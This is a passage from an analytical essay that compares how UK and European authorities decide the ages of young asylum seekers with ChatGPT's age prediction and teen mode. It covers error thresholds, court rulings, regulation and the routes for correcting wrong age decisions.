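The British procedure has a similar third option. When Home Office officers are unsure, they treat the person as a child until a council has assessed them. A full assessment takes weeks, and an adult who spends them in children's accommodation has already caused part of the harm that A represents. Asking for an identity document is much quicker and does less harm, at least for people who have one and don't mind showing it. TechRadar reported that some ChatGPT users do mind, and that many objected less to the extra click than to giving up more personal details.

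ChatGPT also puts less of the burden on children. A flagged account goes into teen mode, and only a user who wants to leave needs to verify their age. If the check is accurate, children who stay in teen mode bear no burden from verification, and a flagged adult loses k instead of A. The cut-off becomes k ÷ (k + C), which lowers it from 9% to 2% in the example. An easy way out of teen mode therefore justifies flagging more accounts, and supports OpenAI's policy of defaulting to teen mode when it is unsure. But the argument fails for adults who cannot verify their age, because they still lose A. According to OpenAI's help page, verification is not available to every account, although adults whom a new prediction has moved into teen mode can verify at any time.

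An unreliable check is worth using in fewer cases. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, gives formulas for medical tests that also work for age. Suppose a selfie check costs 0.2, passes 10% of children as adults and takes 20% of adults for children. The lower limit is then:

(0.2 × A + k) ÷ (0.9 × C + 0.2 × A) = 0.4 ÷ 9.2, or about 4%

The upper limit is:

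(0.8 × A − k) ÷ (0.1 × C + 0.8 × A) = 0.6 ÷ 1.8, or about 33%

The band runs from 4% to 33%, instead of from 2% to 80%. Above 33%, so many children would pass the selfie check that it is better to treat the person as a child without offering it.

Many young adults can't complete an age check or will fail it. *KGI Comments New York SAFE for Kids Act NPRM* (Rescorla and Cooper, 2025) cites a survey in which 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government photo ID. It also cites an Australian trial in which Yoti's face software rejected 53% of 18-year-olds but nobody aged 22 or over. If the two problems are unrelated, about 8% of 18-year-olds would pass neither check. Asylum seekers without papers can't use a document check, so their further check has to be a social worker's assessment.

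### How the share of children changes the answer

Suppose an AI service checks 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to children. It misses 12% of the children, the rate The Decoder relayed for ChatGPT, and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as children, an assumed rate because OpenAI has published no figure. The table repeats the calculation with the same error rates for a service where 2% of users are children, and for 1,000 disputed asylum cases, 57% of which involve children, the share implied by the official figures that POST cites.

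| Per 1,000 people checked | 10% are children | 2% are children | 57% are children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 88 | 18 | 502 |
| Adults flagged | 45 | 49 | 22 |
| Adults as a share of those flagged | 34% | 74% | 4% |
| Children missed | 12 | 2 | 68 |
| Children as a share of those not flagged | 1.4% | 0.3% | 14% |

If 10% of users are children, a third of the people placed in teen mode are adults. Flagging these accounts still does less harm than not flagging them if a missed child is more than about half as bad as a flagged adult. If 2% are children, nearly three quarters of those flagged are adults, and flagging does less harm only if a missed child is at least 2.8 times as bad. In the asylum cases, one in seven of the people the check does not flag is a child. If a missed child is ten times as bad as a flagged adult, a result of "adult" would not justify treating anyone as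 an adult without further evidence.

A service can also restrict everyone until they ask for more. EPIC's *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), from an American privacy group, recommended this for New York's law on addictive social media feeds. Platforms would turn the feeds off for all users and check the age only of those who want them on. In the 10% example, with C at 10 and an accurate check counted as 0.2, the total for flagging is 129: 120 for the 12 missed children and 9 for the 45 adults who have to verify. Restricting everyone adds 0.2 for each adult who asks for the full version, so its total is lower if fewer than 645 of the 900 adults ask. Numbers that low seem more plausible for late-night notifications than for the adult version of a chatbot.

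A program's probabilities can become wrong when the share of children changes. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them, which assumes that the children and adults themselves are no different from before. Suppose a program trained on equal numbers of children and adults gives an account an 80% chance of belonging to a child. If 10% of users are children, the correct figure is 31%. If 2% are, it is 7.5%, which is below the 9% cut-off.

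Migrants' cases have the same problem, and Mostad and colleagues propose that caseworkers choose an assumed spread of ages for each group, for example by country of origin. In a simulation of 1,000 cases, they first assumed that 90% of a group were adults when most were children, and the scan results moved the estimate close to the truth. This is a good way to correct a wrong assumption about a group, but a 16-year-old from a country whose applicants are mostly adults would need stronger evidence of being a child than one from elsewhere.

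Their worked figures contain an error. For one group in which 90% are adults, they give odds of about 4 to 1 that a male with a finished knee and a finished wisdom tooth is an adult. The odds were already 9 to 1 before the scan, and this result can only raise them, because both parts are more likely to be finished in older people. Their conclusion that a cost ratio of 10 would class everyone as a child is therefore unreliable. Mostad and Tamsen estimate that only about 1% of the males with both parts finished in Sweden's 2017 results were children, so the rule would class those males as adults even at that ratio.

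### Can the two errors be weighed at all?

The harms of months in an adult prison, a stolen passport scan and a refused request for erotic fiction cannot be measured in a common unit. The same mistake also affects people differently. One 17-year-old may lose nothing by using the adult version of a chatbot, while another, who is suicidal, may lose an important protection. On this view, a ratio of 10 is a guess, despite its apparent precision.

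The ratio is a guess, but anyone who sets a cut-off is already making that guess, and writing it down lets others dispute it. The ratio often doesn't need to be precise. In the example with 10% children, any ratio from about 0.5 to 71 leads to the same decisions. The exact figure matters most when the evidence is weak, as it is for teenagers at the border.

The weight given to an error can also vary with age. Mostad and colleagues tried a version in which the weight grows with a person's distance from 18, so that misjudging a 16-year-old counts for far more than misjudging someone aged 17.9. New York's proposed rules for social media, as Rescorla and Cooper describe them, similarly allowed a method to treat as adults at most 0.1% of children under 8, 1% of those aged 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. The final rules keep the 1% and 15% limits, according to ZwillGen's *New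 York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). The limits may reflect greater concern for younger children, or only the difficulty of recognising a 17-year-old as a minor.

No such adjustment helps with differences between people of the same age. A service can reduce those by giving the strongest protections, such as crisis support, to every user who seems to need them. This lowers C without the service having to know the user's age.

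A harder problem is that whoever sets the cut-off may count only their own losses. OpenAI loses advertising income when it flags an adult, and it faces lawsuits over harm to children. The adult's lost privacy has little effect on the company unless the adult leaves. The Home Office pays for an adult's place in care but does not bear the loss when a child misses a year of school. Either could apply the formula correctly and still choose a bad cut-off. Ma and colleagues observe that the user, the checking company and the service each control only part of an age decision, so perhaps nobody sees all the losses it causes.

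The two errors should still be weighed against each other, but this is a reason for a regulator to set the weights. Regulators can be one-sided too. New York limits how many children a method may treat as adults but not how many adults it may treat as children, so a method that rejected every user would meet all of the age limits above. The state's attorney general argued that platforms already want adults to get through. Rescorla and Cooper reply that offering several methods costs money, and that a platform may prefer to reject the adults who are expensive to check. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* recommends limits on both errors, and notes that New York does require platforms to measure how many adults they wrongly reject and to let those adults appeal. Meta's settlement with US states seems to have a similar gap, judging by PBS's *With time limits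 and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*.

The most serious objection is that rights should not be traded off according to expected harm at all. With a ratio of 10, the formula allows one child to be sent to adult accommodation if that prevents eleven adults from being wrongly treated as children. The child gets nothing in return and did not agree to bear the risk. If children have a right to protection, sparing any number of adults would not justify knowingly adopting a rule that fails some children.

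No rule can avoid this completely while officials have to place people whose ages they don't know. Accepting every claim to be a child would put more adults in foster homes and shared houses with children, who have the same right to protection. Lueks and colleagues describe a similar dilemma online, where measures to protect minors may infringe the rights of minors and others. But a right can rule out some options before any weighing starts. A government could refuse to detain or imprison anyone whose age is in doubt, and use expected harm only to choose among the remaining options. That seems the better approach where a mistake can't be undone. Relying on expected harm alone is easier to defend for a chatbot restriction that most adults can lift with a selfie or a document.

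### What a service would have to publish

An outsider can't judge a cut-off from a single error rate. To apply the rule, they would need the following figures:

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The cut-off, and what happens to people on each side of it | Which decisions the service is making |
| Both error rates at each age, especially 16 to 20 | How many people each decision harms |
| The share of children among those checked, and how the service estimated it | Whether most of the people flagged are children |
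| How many accounts just above and just below the cut-off belong to children | Whether the probabilities are accurate, and the cost ratio they imply |
| How many people started, passed, failed or gave up on the further check | How much an adult loses by being flagged |

The error rates should cover the whole process, because several acceptable methods can combine into a poor process. If two methods each pass 15% of 17-year-olds and their errors are independent, a 17-year-old who may try both has a 28% chance of getting through. The service should also break the rates down by group. The NYC Health Department (2025) supported New York's age-based limits but was concerned about large differences by sex, ethnicity and image quality.

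Services would have to state what they count as an error. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, New York's rules count inconclusive results among the children treated as adults, while the Meta settlement leaves out cases where users got around the check. Athar and colleagues report that the international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 calls for both error rates and a comparison between groups. New York will collect much of this information in annual test reports, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that the state does not require anyone to publish them.

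A service could also show how its results change with the ratio. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, uses the same formula and reports results for seven ratios from 0.1 to 9, fixed in advance. Even if a service didn't state its ratio, publishing the fourth figure in the table would reveal it. If 30% of the accounts at the cut-off belong to children, the service is acting as if missing a child were about 2.3 times as bad as flagging an adult.

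## When age stays uncertain, who gets the benefit of the doubt?

In asylum cases, the benefit of the doubt usually goes to the person who claims to be a child. ChatGPT also treats a user whose age is uncertain as a child, but that user has usually claimed to be an adult, so the rule means disbelieving them and making them prove their age. Lawmakers have set large penalties for failing to protect children online and almost none for restricting an adult by mistake.

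### Three rules for a close case

A young man from Iran, known in court as CJ, told Cardiff council that he was a child. He had given different ages since arriving in Britain, and the council concluded that he was an adult. At trial he relied on three documents from Iran. The judge, Mr Justice Ouseley, was not satisfied that they were authentic, but CJ had obtained them so quickly that the judge called it "quite a close decision", Local Government Lawyer reported. The judge ruled for the council, though he had hoped to avoid resorting to the burden of proof.

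The standard of proof in such a case is the balance of probabilities, so the court asks which age is more likely. The burden of proof matters only if the evidence is evenly balanced, when the side that carries it loses. The benefit of the doubt can decide more cases, because it can favour someone even when the evidence leans slightly against them. The table shows how four possible rules would apply to a case like CJ's.

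| Chance that he was a child | He must prove he was a child | The council must prove he was an adult | Nobody has the burden | Benefit of the doubt: a child unless 90% likely to be an adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | child | child | child | child |
| 50% | adult | child | the court must weigh the evidence again | child |
| 30% | adult | adult | adult | child |
| 5% | adult | adult | adult | adult |

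The first three rules give different results only when the chance that the person is a child is exactly 50%. The fourth also protects someone who is probably an adult but may well be a child.

### What the English courts decided

The first important judgment was the High Court's *R (B) v Merton London Borough Council* (2003). B, from the Ivory Coast, said he was 17. A social worker interviewed him for 25 to 45 minutes through a telephone interpreter, passing the phone back and forth. She thought he was at least 18, and the council's letter told him only that it had adopted the Home Office's view. A paediatrician later put his age at 18, give or take two years. B's lawyer relied on this estimate, but the judge, Stanley Burnton, pointed out that it supported the council equally well.

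The judge, Stanley Burnton, ruled that a council must make its own decision, give reasons and let the young person answer any doubts about their story. Except in clear cases, it must also look beyond appearance. He set aside the council's decision on B's age because the social worker had never asked B about apparent inconsistencies in his story. He did not find the burden of proof helpful, and said social workers should not start out inclined to assume that someone is an adult or a child.

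In *R (on the application of A) v London Borough of Croydon* (2009), the UK Supreme Court ruled that courts have the final say on whether someone is a child. Councils had argued that a court could overturn their decisions only if they were unfair or irrational. Lady Hale reasoned that whether a child is "in need" requires value judgments, which Parliament left to councils, but whether someone is a child has "a right or a wrong answer". A court must therefore decide that question if the dispute continues, and it can overturn a decision that social workers reached carefully and reasonably.

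In CJ's case, the High Court noted that the Croydon judgment had not settled who carries the burden of proof, and placed it on the claimant if the court could not otherwise determine his age. The Court of Appeal rejected that approach in December 2011. According to Nearly Legal's *When Age is Not Just a Number Part II* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that "there is no hurdle which the claimant must overcome", and that the council has none either. The court only has to decide whether the person was probably a child.

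This is fair to both sides, but it gives no rule for a true tie. The judge must still choose, and may do so by instinct without admitting it. A burden of proof would at least make the choice visible.

### "Significantly over 18"

Immigration officers cannot hold a trial at the border, so they follow the Home Office's two-officer rule, which favours the claimed age unless the person very strongly appears to be significantly over 18.

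In March 2014 an Eritrean known as BF told police in Tunbridge Wells that he was 16 and had arrived that day in the back of a lorry. Two officers judged him to be significantly over 18, and the more senior one thought he was in his mid-20s. Italy had recorded the same day and month of birth but the year as 1988 instead of 1998, apparently from BF's own statement. The Home Office detained him for a total of almost nine months. Newport council twice assessed him as an adult, but independent social workers then accepted his claimed age. The Home Office still disputed their finding when his case reached the UK Supreme Court as *R (BF (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021).

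The two-officer rule protects a child only if the second officer is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. If each officer mistook 12% of 17-year-olds for adults, and their errors were independent, both would misjudge only about 1.4%. But both officers see the same tired face, and if they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 12%.

The guidance was meant to make the second judgement independent. The officer had to see the person rather than rely on a photograph, because lighting, exposure and camera quality can change how old someone looks. The same warning applies to the facial age estimates that the Home Office plans to give officers.

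The word "significantly" is another weak point, because the Home Office deliberately did not say how far over 18 it meant. One officer could therefore apply the rule to anyone who seemed over 20, while another applied it only to people who seemed at least 25.

### The "over 25" rule

In 2019 the Court of Appeal agreed with BF that the policy was unlawful because it left a risk of detaining children. Lord Justice Underhill relied on paediatricians' advice that estimates of age can be wrong by as much as five years either way, and thought the guidance should have told officers so. Allowing for a five-year error would mean a threshold of 23. A lower tribunal had thought the error might be seven years, which would mean a threshold of 25. In May 2019 the Home Office told officers to treat people as adults only if they very strongly appeared to be 25 or older.

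The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in July 2021. It held that guidance is unlawful if it directs officials to break the law, but not merely because officials who follow it may make mistakes. Parliament had set the limit at 18, and the government did not have to build in a margin large enough to remove every risk. The judges also objected that a cut-off of 23 or 25 would treat many adults as children and undermine the purpose of the law.

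A simple model illustrates both sides of this argument. If officers' estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, about 95% fall within five years of the true age. The table shows how often one officer would then make each mistake.

| Mistake | Cut-off 20 | Cut-off 23 | Cut-off 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old treated as an adult | 12% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 20-year-old treated as a child | 50% | 88% | 98% |
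| 24-year-old treated as a child | 5% | 34% | 66% |

Raising the cut-off from 20 to 23 protects many children, while raising it again to 25 protects few more and sends most 24-year-olds to children's services. This assumes that officers do not systematically overestimate teenagers' ages. If they think the average 17-year-old looks 19, about 5% of 17-year-olds are misjudged as adults with a cut-off of 23, and 0.8% with a cut-off of 25. Nobody has measured officers' bias on people of known age, so we can't tell from the record which cut-off is better.

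The Helen Bamber Foundation wants the Home Office to restore the "over 25" rule, according to EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics*. The foundation's strongest evidence is the number of decisions to treat people as adults that social workers later reverse. The main objection is that adults would enter foster homes and take places meant for children. Even Underhill accepted that treating obvious adults as children burdens councils and discredits the system, and he noted that someone with no genuine asylum claim can abscond more easily from a foster home than from detention.

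The higher cut-off might not have helped BF, because an officer who thought he was in his mid-20s might have treated him as an adult under either rule.

Restoring the rule could also be legally risky. The UK Supreme Court suggested that a cut-off of 23 or 25 might contradict the statute, though it left open whether the duty to safeguard children could justify such a cut-off. Ministers could avoid that risk by asking Parliament to set the margin.

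The charity also proposes notifying a council automatically whenever officers reject someone's claim to be a child, which does not raise this problem. Officers could still place a child with adults on the first night, but a social worker would hear about it without the child having to find a lawyer. This seems the better first step, and the resulting assessments would help show how high the cut-off needs to be.

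### The presumption of minority in Europe

International bodies go further than the English courts. In 2017 two United Nations committees, one on children's rights and one on migrant workers, advised states to give the benefit of the doubt "to the individual being assessed". They also advised states to treat available documents as genuine unless proved otherwise, and to avoid bone and dental tests. The European Court of Human Rights quoted this advice in its 2022 judgment *Darboe and Camara v. Italy*, which made the presumption of minority part of the right to respect for private life.

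Ousainou Darboe's health card gave his date of birth as 22 February 1999, which made him 17 when Italy placed him in an overcrowded centre for adults in 2016. Officials X-rayed his wrist and hand without explaining the procedure or its consequences, and the medical report gave no margin of error. Nobody issued a formal decision that he was an adult, so he had nothing to appeal. He stayed in the centre for more than four months and, if the date on his card was right, turned 18 within weeks of leaving.

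The court found that Italy had violated Darboe's rights by failing to presume that he was a child and by not providing the safeguards that follow from that presumption, including a guardian or representative, a lawyer and information about the assessment. It did not decide whether he had been a child. A state may assess a person's age when it is in doubt, but it has to protect them during the assessment.

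The presumption is weaker if officials can easily declare that no doubt remains. In *F.B. v. Belgium* (2025), a Guinean girl said she was 16 and gave Belgium a copy of her birth certificate. X-rays of her teeth, hand, wrist and collarbone put her age at 21.7, with a standard deviation of two years. Belgium ended her support as an unaccompanied child (Desmet, Derluyn and Lembrechts, 2025, *A mixed assessment on age assessment*). Twelve days later the foreign ministry advised that her papers might not be authentic, too late to influence the decision.

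The girl's estimated age was 21.7. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 19.7, which leaves no apparent doubt that she was an adult, but subtracting two gives 17.7, which leaves some. If the errors follow a bell curve and we ignore her likely age before the test, the chance that she was under 18 was about 3%. The presumption of minority protects her only if the authorities count a chance that small as doubt.

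Italy has a rule for these cases, but it covers only possible victims of trafficking. Since January 2017, the medical report must state the lowest and highest possible age. If a judge cannot establish the age beyond reasonable doubt, the law presumes that the person is a minor.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in F.B.'s favour without deciding whether the X-rays were reliable. It found that Belgium had not shown that she knew her consent to them was necessary, and that less invasive methods should have been used first. Desmet and colleagues, whose research centres submitted arguments in the case, criticise the court for saying little about the benefit of the doubt. They also report that Belgium's governing parties have proposed moving towards a "presumption of majority" for people who are clearly adults.

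Under the European Union's new asylum procedure regulation, which applies from June 2026, officials must start with a multidisciplinary assessment that includes interviews, a visual assessment and a review of documents, according to the Council of the EU's *Age assessment and representation of unaccompanied minors* (2026). They may ask for a medical examination only as a last resort, and if doubts remain they must assume that the applicant is a minor. The EU's 2013 rules already required that assumption, but let states go straight to a medical test. Under the new regulation, officials would have to treat F.B.'s documents as genuine unless there was evidence against them.

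The regulation does not cover young people who have not applied for asylum. Fernández de Angulo (2026) also objects that it keeps medical tests, and that its preamble lets authorities use more invasive ones if the first are inconclusive. A further test may make officials more confident without making them more accurate, as the Swedish scans showed.

| Source of the rule | While officials are still checking | If doubt remains at the end |
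|---|---|---|
| English law | Officers treat the person as a child unless two of them think the person is significantly over 18 | The court decides which age is more likely, with no burden on either side |
| *Darboe and Camara* | The state must presume that the person is a child and provide safeguards | The court did not have to decide |
| UN committees | The person gets the benefit of the doubt | The person gets the benefit of the doubt |
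| EU regulation | The state appoints a temporary representative | The state assumes that the person is a child |

### When the user claims to be an adult

The European judgment describes the presumption as protecting someone "declaring to be a minor". Most ChatGPT users who might fall under a similar rule have declared that they are adults. The UN committees' wording is even less helpful to OpenAI because it gives the benefit of the doubt to the individual, which, taken literally, would mean believing a user who claims to be 30.

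In asylum cases, helping the individual and protecting a possible child usually lead to the same decision. Online, these aims conflict, so the presumption that a person of uncertain age is a child cannot simply be copied. Whether it is justified there depends on which of the reasons for it still apply.

| Reason to presume that someone is a child | Disputed asylum case | Doubtful chatbot account |
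|---|---|---|
| Treating a child as an adult is the worse mistake | Yes, because it can lead to detention or shared rooms with adults | Usually, but the difference is smaller because teen mode protects children imperfectly |
| The person can't easily prove their age | Often true | True for a minority of adults, who are then stuck with the presumption |
| The decision-maker has far more power | Yes, the state can detain the person | Partly, because the user can choose another service |
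| The presumption gives the person something | Care, housing and usually school | For an adult, only restrictions, apart from the lack of advertisements |

The first reason can justify temporarily putting doubtful accounts in teen mode, but it does not by itself justify making an adult hand over a selfie or passport scan to get out. A migrant whom officials presume to be a child gives up nothing to receive that protection, though the later assessment may be intrusive. An adult ChatGPT user loses access first and must then give up some privacy to recover it.

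People in both settings have an incentive to lie about their age, but that does not decide how to treat uncertain cases either. Asylum officials know about the incentive and still give claimants of uncertain age the benefit of the doubt, because a mistake could seriously harm a child. If the online rule has the same justification, it should apply where the adult version is much more dangerous to a child than teen mode. That risk justifies keeping a user of uncertain age out of sexual role play, but it is a poor reason to block a frank answer about medicine.

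The Home Office says that migrant children sometimes claim to be adults so that officials don't separate them from friends. An officer who disbelieves such a child and sends them to a council protects the child from the consequences of that claim. Few people would call this unfair, even though the child does not get the outcome they asked for. A 15-year-old who gives ChatGPT a false date of birth to appear older is in much the same position.

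A 17-year-old has a stronger claim to be heard than a younger child. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the European judges quoted in Darboe's case, requires states to give a child's views weight according to age and maturity. The Convention binds states, not OpenAI, but the principle is a reason to relax the restrictions gradually as users get older. This would also make a mistake about someone near 18 less harmful.

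A border age assessment starts only when an officer doubts a particular person's age, whereas age-check software can return an uncertain result for any user. A rule that treats every uncertain case as a child therefore also covers adults about whom the software has too little data. The presumption would be easier to defend if a service needed some positive sign that the user was a child before applying it.

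### Who carries the doubt on ChatGPT

OpenAI does not require such a sign. It defaults to teen mode when it is "not confident" of a user's age and, according to its January announcement, when it has incomplete information. Someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in gives it very little information, so the rule ought to put them in teen mode too. But the announcement does not mention logged-out users, and detection for them was still an open question in August.

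How the default shares out the mistakes depends on how often the software is unsure. Suppose it checks 900 adults and 100 children, with these invented results:

| Prediction | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the user is an adult | 780 | 12 |
| Unsure | 100 | 28 |
| Confident that the user is a child | 20 | 60 |

If unsure cases go into teen mode, 120 adults face restrictions and 12 children get the adult version. If they go into the adult version, 20 adults face restrictions and 40 children get the adult version. OpenAI's default of teen mode restricts 100 more adults to protect 28 more children. By the rule set out earlier, this default does less harm if missing a child is at least 3.6 times as bad as restricting an adult, before counting how easily adults can get out of teen mode.

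When the software flags an age as uncertain, the burden falls on adults. The default does not help the 12 children, who bear the burden of uncertainty that the software fails to flag.

OpenAI can also change the balance without changing its stated policy. If it relabelled half the unsure group as confidently adult, 50 adults would avoid the restrictions and 14 more children would be missed, but OpenAI could still truthfully say that it defaults to safety when unsure. Its phrase "not confident" is as flexible as the Home Office's "significantly over 18". The Home Office at least requires two people to agree that the evidence is very strong, whereas OpenAI has not published the level of confidence it requires.

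### What regulators demand

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. Social media services that allow other seriously harmful material, such as content encouraging suicide, must also use them to keep children away from it. Ofcom, the regulator, judges checks by their technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, but sets no maximum error rate. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

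The Act, as Parliament passed it, applied to search engines, services that publish pornography and services that let users share content with each other. A chatbot that fit none of these categories was not covered, however many children used it.

Australia introduced a minimum age of 16 for social media in December 2025. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to enforce it face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 extend age checks to AI companion chatbots that can produce sexual content or material encouraging self-harm.

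The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, with fines for violations of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither law requires every chatbot to check every user's age.

California has moved further towards a general requirement. In September 2026 it extended age checks to AI chatbots and addictive feeds, according to McConvey (2026) in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. The state is also making device-based checks the standard method. Its 2025 law on age signals from operating systems, which takes effect in 2027, set penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, but no equivalent penalty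 per affected adult.

### Penalties on one side

None of these laws sets a fine for each adult whom a service wrongly treats as a child. They do give adults some protection:

| Place | Protection for adults | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Services must accept complaints from users who lose access because a check got their age wrong | A limit on how many adults a service may get wrong |
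| Australia | A social media platform can't make a government identity document the only way to prove age | Adults whom the other methods also misjudge |
| European Union | The Digital Services Act doesn't oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor | Adults who lose access without giving extra data |

Data protection law adds a penalty, but for mishandling data rather than for restricting adults. In 2025 European regulators adopted ten principles for handling personal data in age checks, as reported in Biometric Update's *EU Data Protection Board adopts age assurance statement with guiding principles*. A company that collects too much data from adults can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but it avoids that risk if it restricts them without collecting any data.

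The gap exists mainly because restricting an adult is usually legal. A private company may generally limit what its chatbot does for any customer, unless it discriminates unlawfully or breaks a promise to a subscriber. At the border, however, English law recognises mistakes in either direction, because the UK Supreme Court held that officers who treat an adult as a child also defeat the purpose of the law.

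A penalty's effect on a company depends on how likely regulators are to impose it. Suppose a service faced a $2,500 penalty for every child it missed and lost $5 in revenue for every adult it restricted. If it cared only about money, it would restrict anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of being a child. If regulators penalised only one missed child in a hundred, the expected cost of missing a child would fall to $25 and the cut-off would rise to about 17%. Heavy penalties that regulators rarely impose may therefore leave children exposed, while reliable enforcement could lead companies to put almost every adult whose age is in doubt into teen mode.

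The Home Office's record suggests that making an agency liable for one kind of error is not enough to make it cautious. The courts have held that the Home Office must pay damages for unlawfully detaining a child, even if officers reasonably believed the child was an adult. Border officers still misjudge hundreds of children a year as adults. Many of these children never bring a claim, and damages for detention don't help those whom officers send to adult hotels instead.

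Some laws also give companies a reason not to find out users' ages. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots gives extra protection to users whom the operator knows to be minors. A company that predicts ages may gain that knowledge and the duties that come with it, while a competitor that doesn't check may avoid both. Requiring age checks removes this advantage but makes the lack of protection for adults more important.

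Lawmakers could reduce the pressure to over-restrict by limiting how often companies mistake adults for children as well as children for adults, as some researchers have proposed for New York. They could also require companies that treat users of uncertain age as children to offer a free check that doesn't require a government document and doesn't keep the evidence. The company would then bear most of the cost of its default. Adults whose age the software underestimates from their faces, and who have no other accepted proof, would still need a person to consider their case.

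## Can a wrong result be put right?

If ChatGPT wrongly classifies an adult as a child, the adult can usually correct the mistake with a selfie or a passport. If border officers wrongly classify a migrant child as an adult, social workers or judges can make a fresh decision about the child's age. This review is far more thorough, but it can take more than a year and usually requires a lawyer. A child whom ChatGPT classifies as an adult is the least likely to get a correction, because the child has no reason to ask for one.

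### From an asylum hotel to a social worker

The border decision carries no right of appeal, as Jha notes. The only legal challenge is judicial review, a court case about whether a public body acted lawfully. The quicker route is to persuade a council to make its own assessment.

Under the Home Office's referral procedure, updated in June 2026, staff at an asylum hotel who hear a resident claim to be a child must ask the department's Age Dispute Resolution Team what decisions it has on record (*Standard Operating Procedure*, 2026). A charity can ask too, but needs the young person's written consent. The team aims to reply within 24 hours, not counting weekends.

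The reply shows only whether somebody has already decided the person's age. If nobody has, hotel staff must refer the person to the council. If officers have already judged the person to be an adult, staff refer them only if the staff have their own concerns or someone has submitted further arguments. Otherwise, staff suggest a lawyer and give the person the council's contact details. A 16-year-old's chance of having the decision reviewed can therefore depend on whether a hotel worker thinks they look young.

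Correcting a wrong result can also depend on luck. An Ethiopian known as UYR told police in March 2025 that he was 15. Social workers in Bedford decided after a brief assessment that he was clearly an adult. The Home Office moved him to Derby, where he approached the council himself, and Derby's social workers reached the same conclusion. The Home Office then moved him to Manchester, where he collapsed and went to hospital. A nurse there thought he looked very young and alerted Manchester's social workers, who placed him in foster care.

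Someone whom the National Age Assessment Board has assessed can send it new evidence at any time. The Home Office's staff guidance, *National Age Assessment Board* (2026), requires the Board to reassess the person if the evidence creates a realistic prospect of a different result, and to explain a refusal in writing. But one or both of the original assessors normally carry out the reassessment, often without another interview.

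Documents can be decisive, if the young person can get them and keep them. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of barristers, describes an Afghan known as SS who didn't know his date of birth and gave the Home Office a random one when he arrived. That date made him 17, so three months later officials moved him to adult accommodation. He then obtained an Afghan identity document that put his birth in 2007, and a charity, Young Roots, referred him to Croydon council. Croydon took him into care and asked the Board to assess him. He had to go to court to overturn the Board's result, in one of the first successful challenges to it.

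Another young Afghan gave his original identity document to Southwark council, and a thief took it from a council officer's car. Five months later the council assessed him as 23, five years older than he claimed, according to his lawyers, Duncan Lewis. He moved to adult accommodation and soon became homeless.

### Going to court

In England and Wales, a claimant normally writes first to the body that made the decision, which has about 14 days to reply. The claimant must apply to the court promptly, normally within three months of the decision. A judge then considers whether the case is arguable. If it is, the court holds a full hearing and decides the claimant's age itself.

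One completed case is that of ARO, a Sudanese teenager, in the Upper Tribunal's *JR-2024-LON-001201*:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2023 | ARO arrives and says he is 16. The Home Office gives him a date of birth that makes him 24. |
| 8 December 2023 | Islington council puts him in his mid-20s after one visit. |
| 8 March 2024 | His lawyers lodge the claim. |
| 24 April 2024 | A judge lets the case proceed and orders Islington to care for him as a child in the meantime. |
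| 28–31 January 2025 | Two judges hear the evidence. |
| 15 May 2025 | They rule that he was born on 20 September 2007, as he had said. |

ARO was treated as an adult for about 20 weeks and, by the time he won, was four months from turning 18. He needed a solicitor, a barrister, an independent social worker's report and a litigation friend, an adult who conducts a case on a child's behalf. His half-brother also gave evidence. The council made the case harder to prepare. Almost a year before the hearing, his lawyers had asked it for the social workers' notes of their visit, but it did not produce the handwritten ones until lunch on the second day.

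ARO had public funding, and the judges ordered Islington to pay his costs. The loser usually pays the winner's costs, which can deter people without public funding. Public Law Project's *Costs rules in judicial review* (2026) found that costs rules create significant obstacles at every stage of judicial review, though it did not look specifically at age cases. Recent figures for the cost of an age case are hard to find. An old BuzzFeed News report, *Wrongly classifying child asylum seekers as adults has cost*, put Croydon council's spending at £24,771 per case, nearly double the figure six years earlier.

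Other claimants wait longer than ARO. The Upper Tribunal's *R (on the application of NXP and NAN) v Secretary of State* (2026) concerned an Afghan who lodged his claim in December 2024 and a Vietnamese trafficking victim who lodged hers in May 2025, six days before she turned 18 by her own account. In April 2026 both were still waiting for a hearing on their ages, although councils were looking after them. In the Upper Tribunal's *JR-2026-LON-000107* (2026), a Sudanese man who said he was 16 when he arrived in 2022 was 20 by his own account when a judge ruled on a procedural question.

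Long waits make temporary protection important. In *Derby City Council v UYR, R (on the application of)* (2025), the council argued that a court should order it only for claimants with a strong case, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. A claimant needs only to show that there is a serious issue to decide. The judge then weighs the harm to a child wrongly left among adults against the cost to the council and the risk of housing an adult with children. One reason for this lower threshold is that the court will eventually decide the age itself, so it need not defer to the council. Another is that councils must house every child in need, so giving one claimant a place doesn't push another child down a waiting list. UYR still didn't get his order against Derby, because Manchester was already looking after him.

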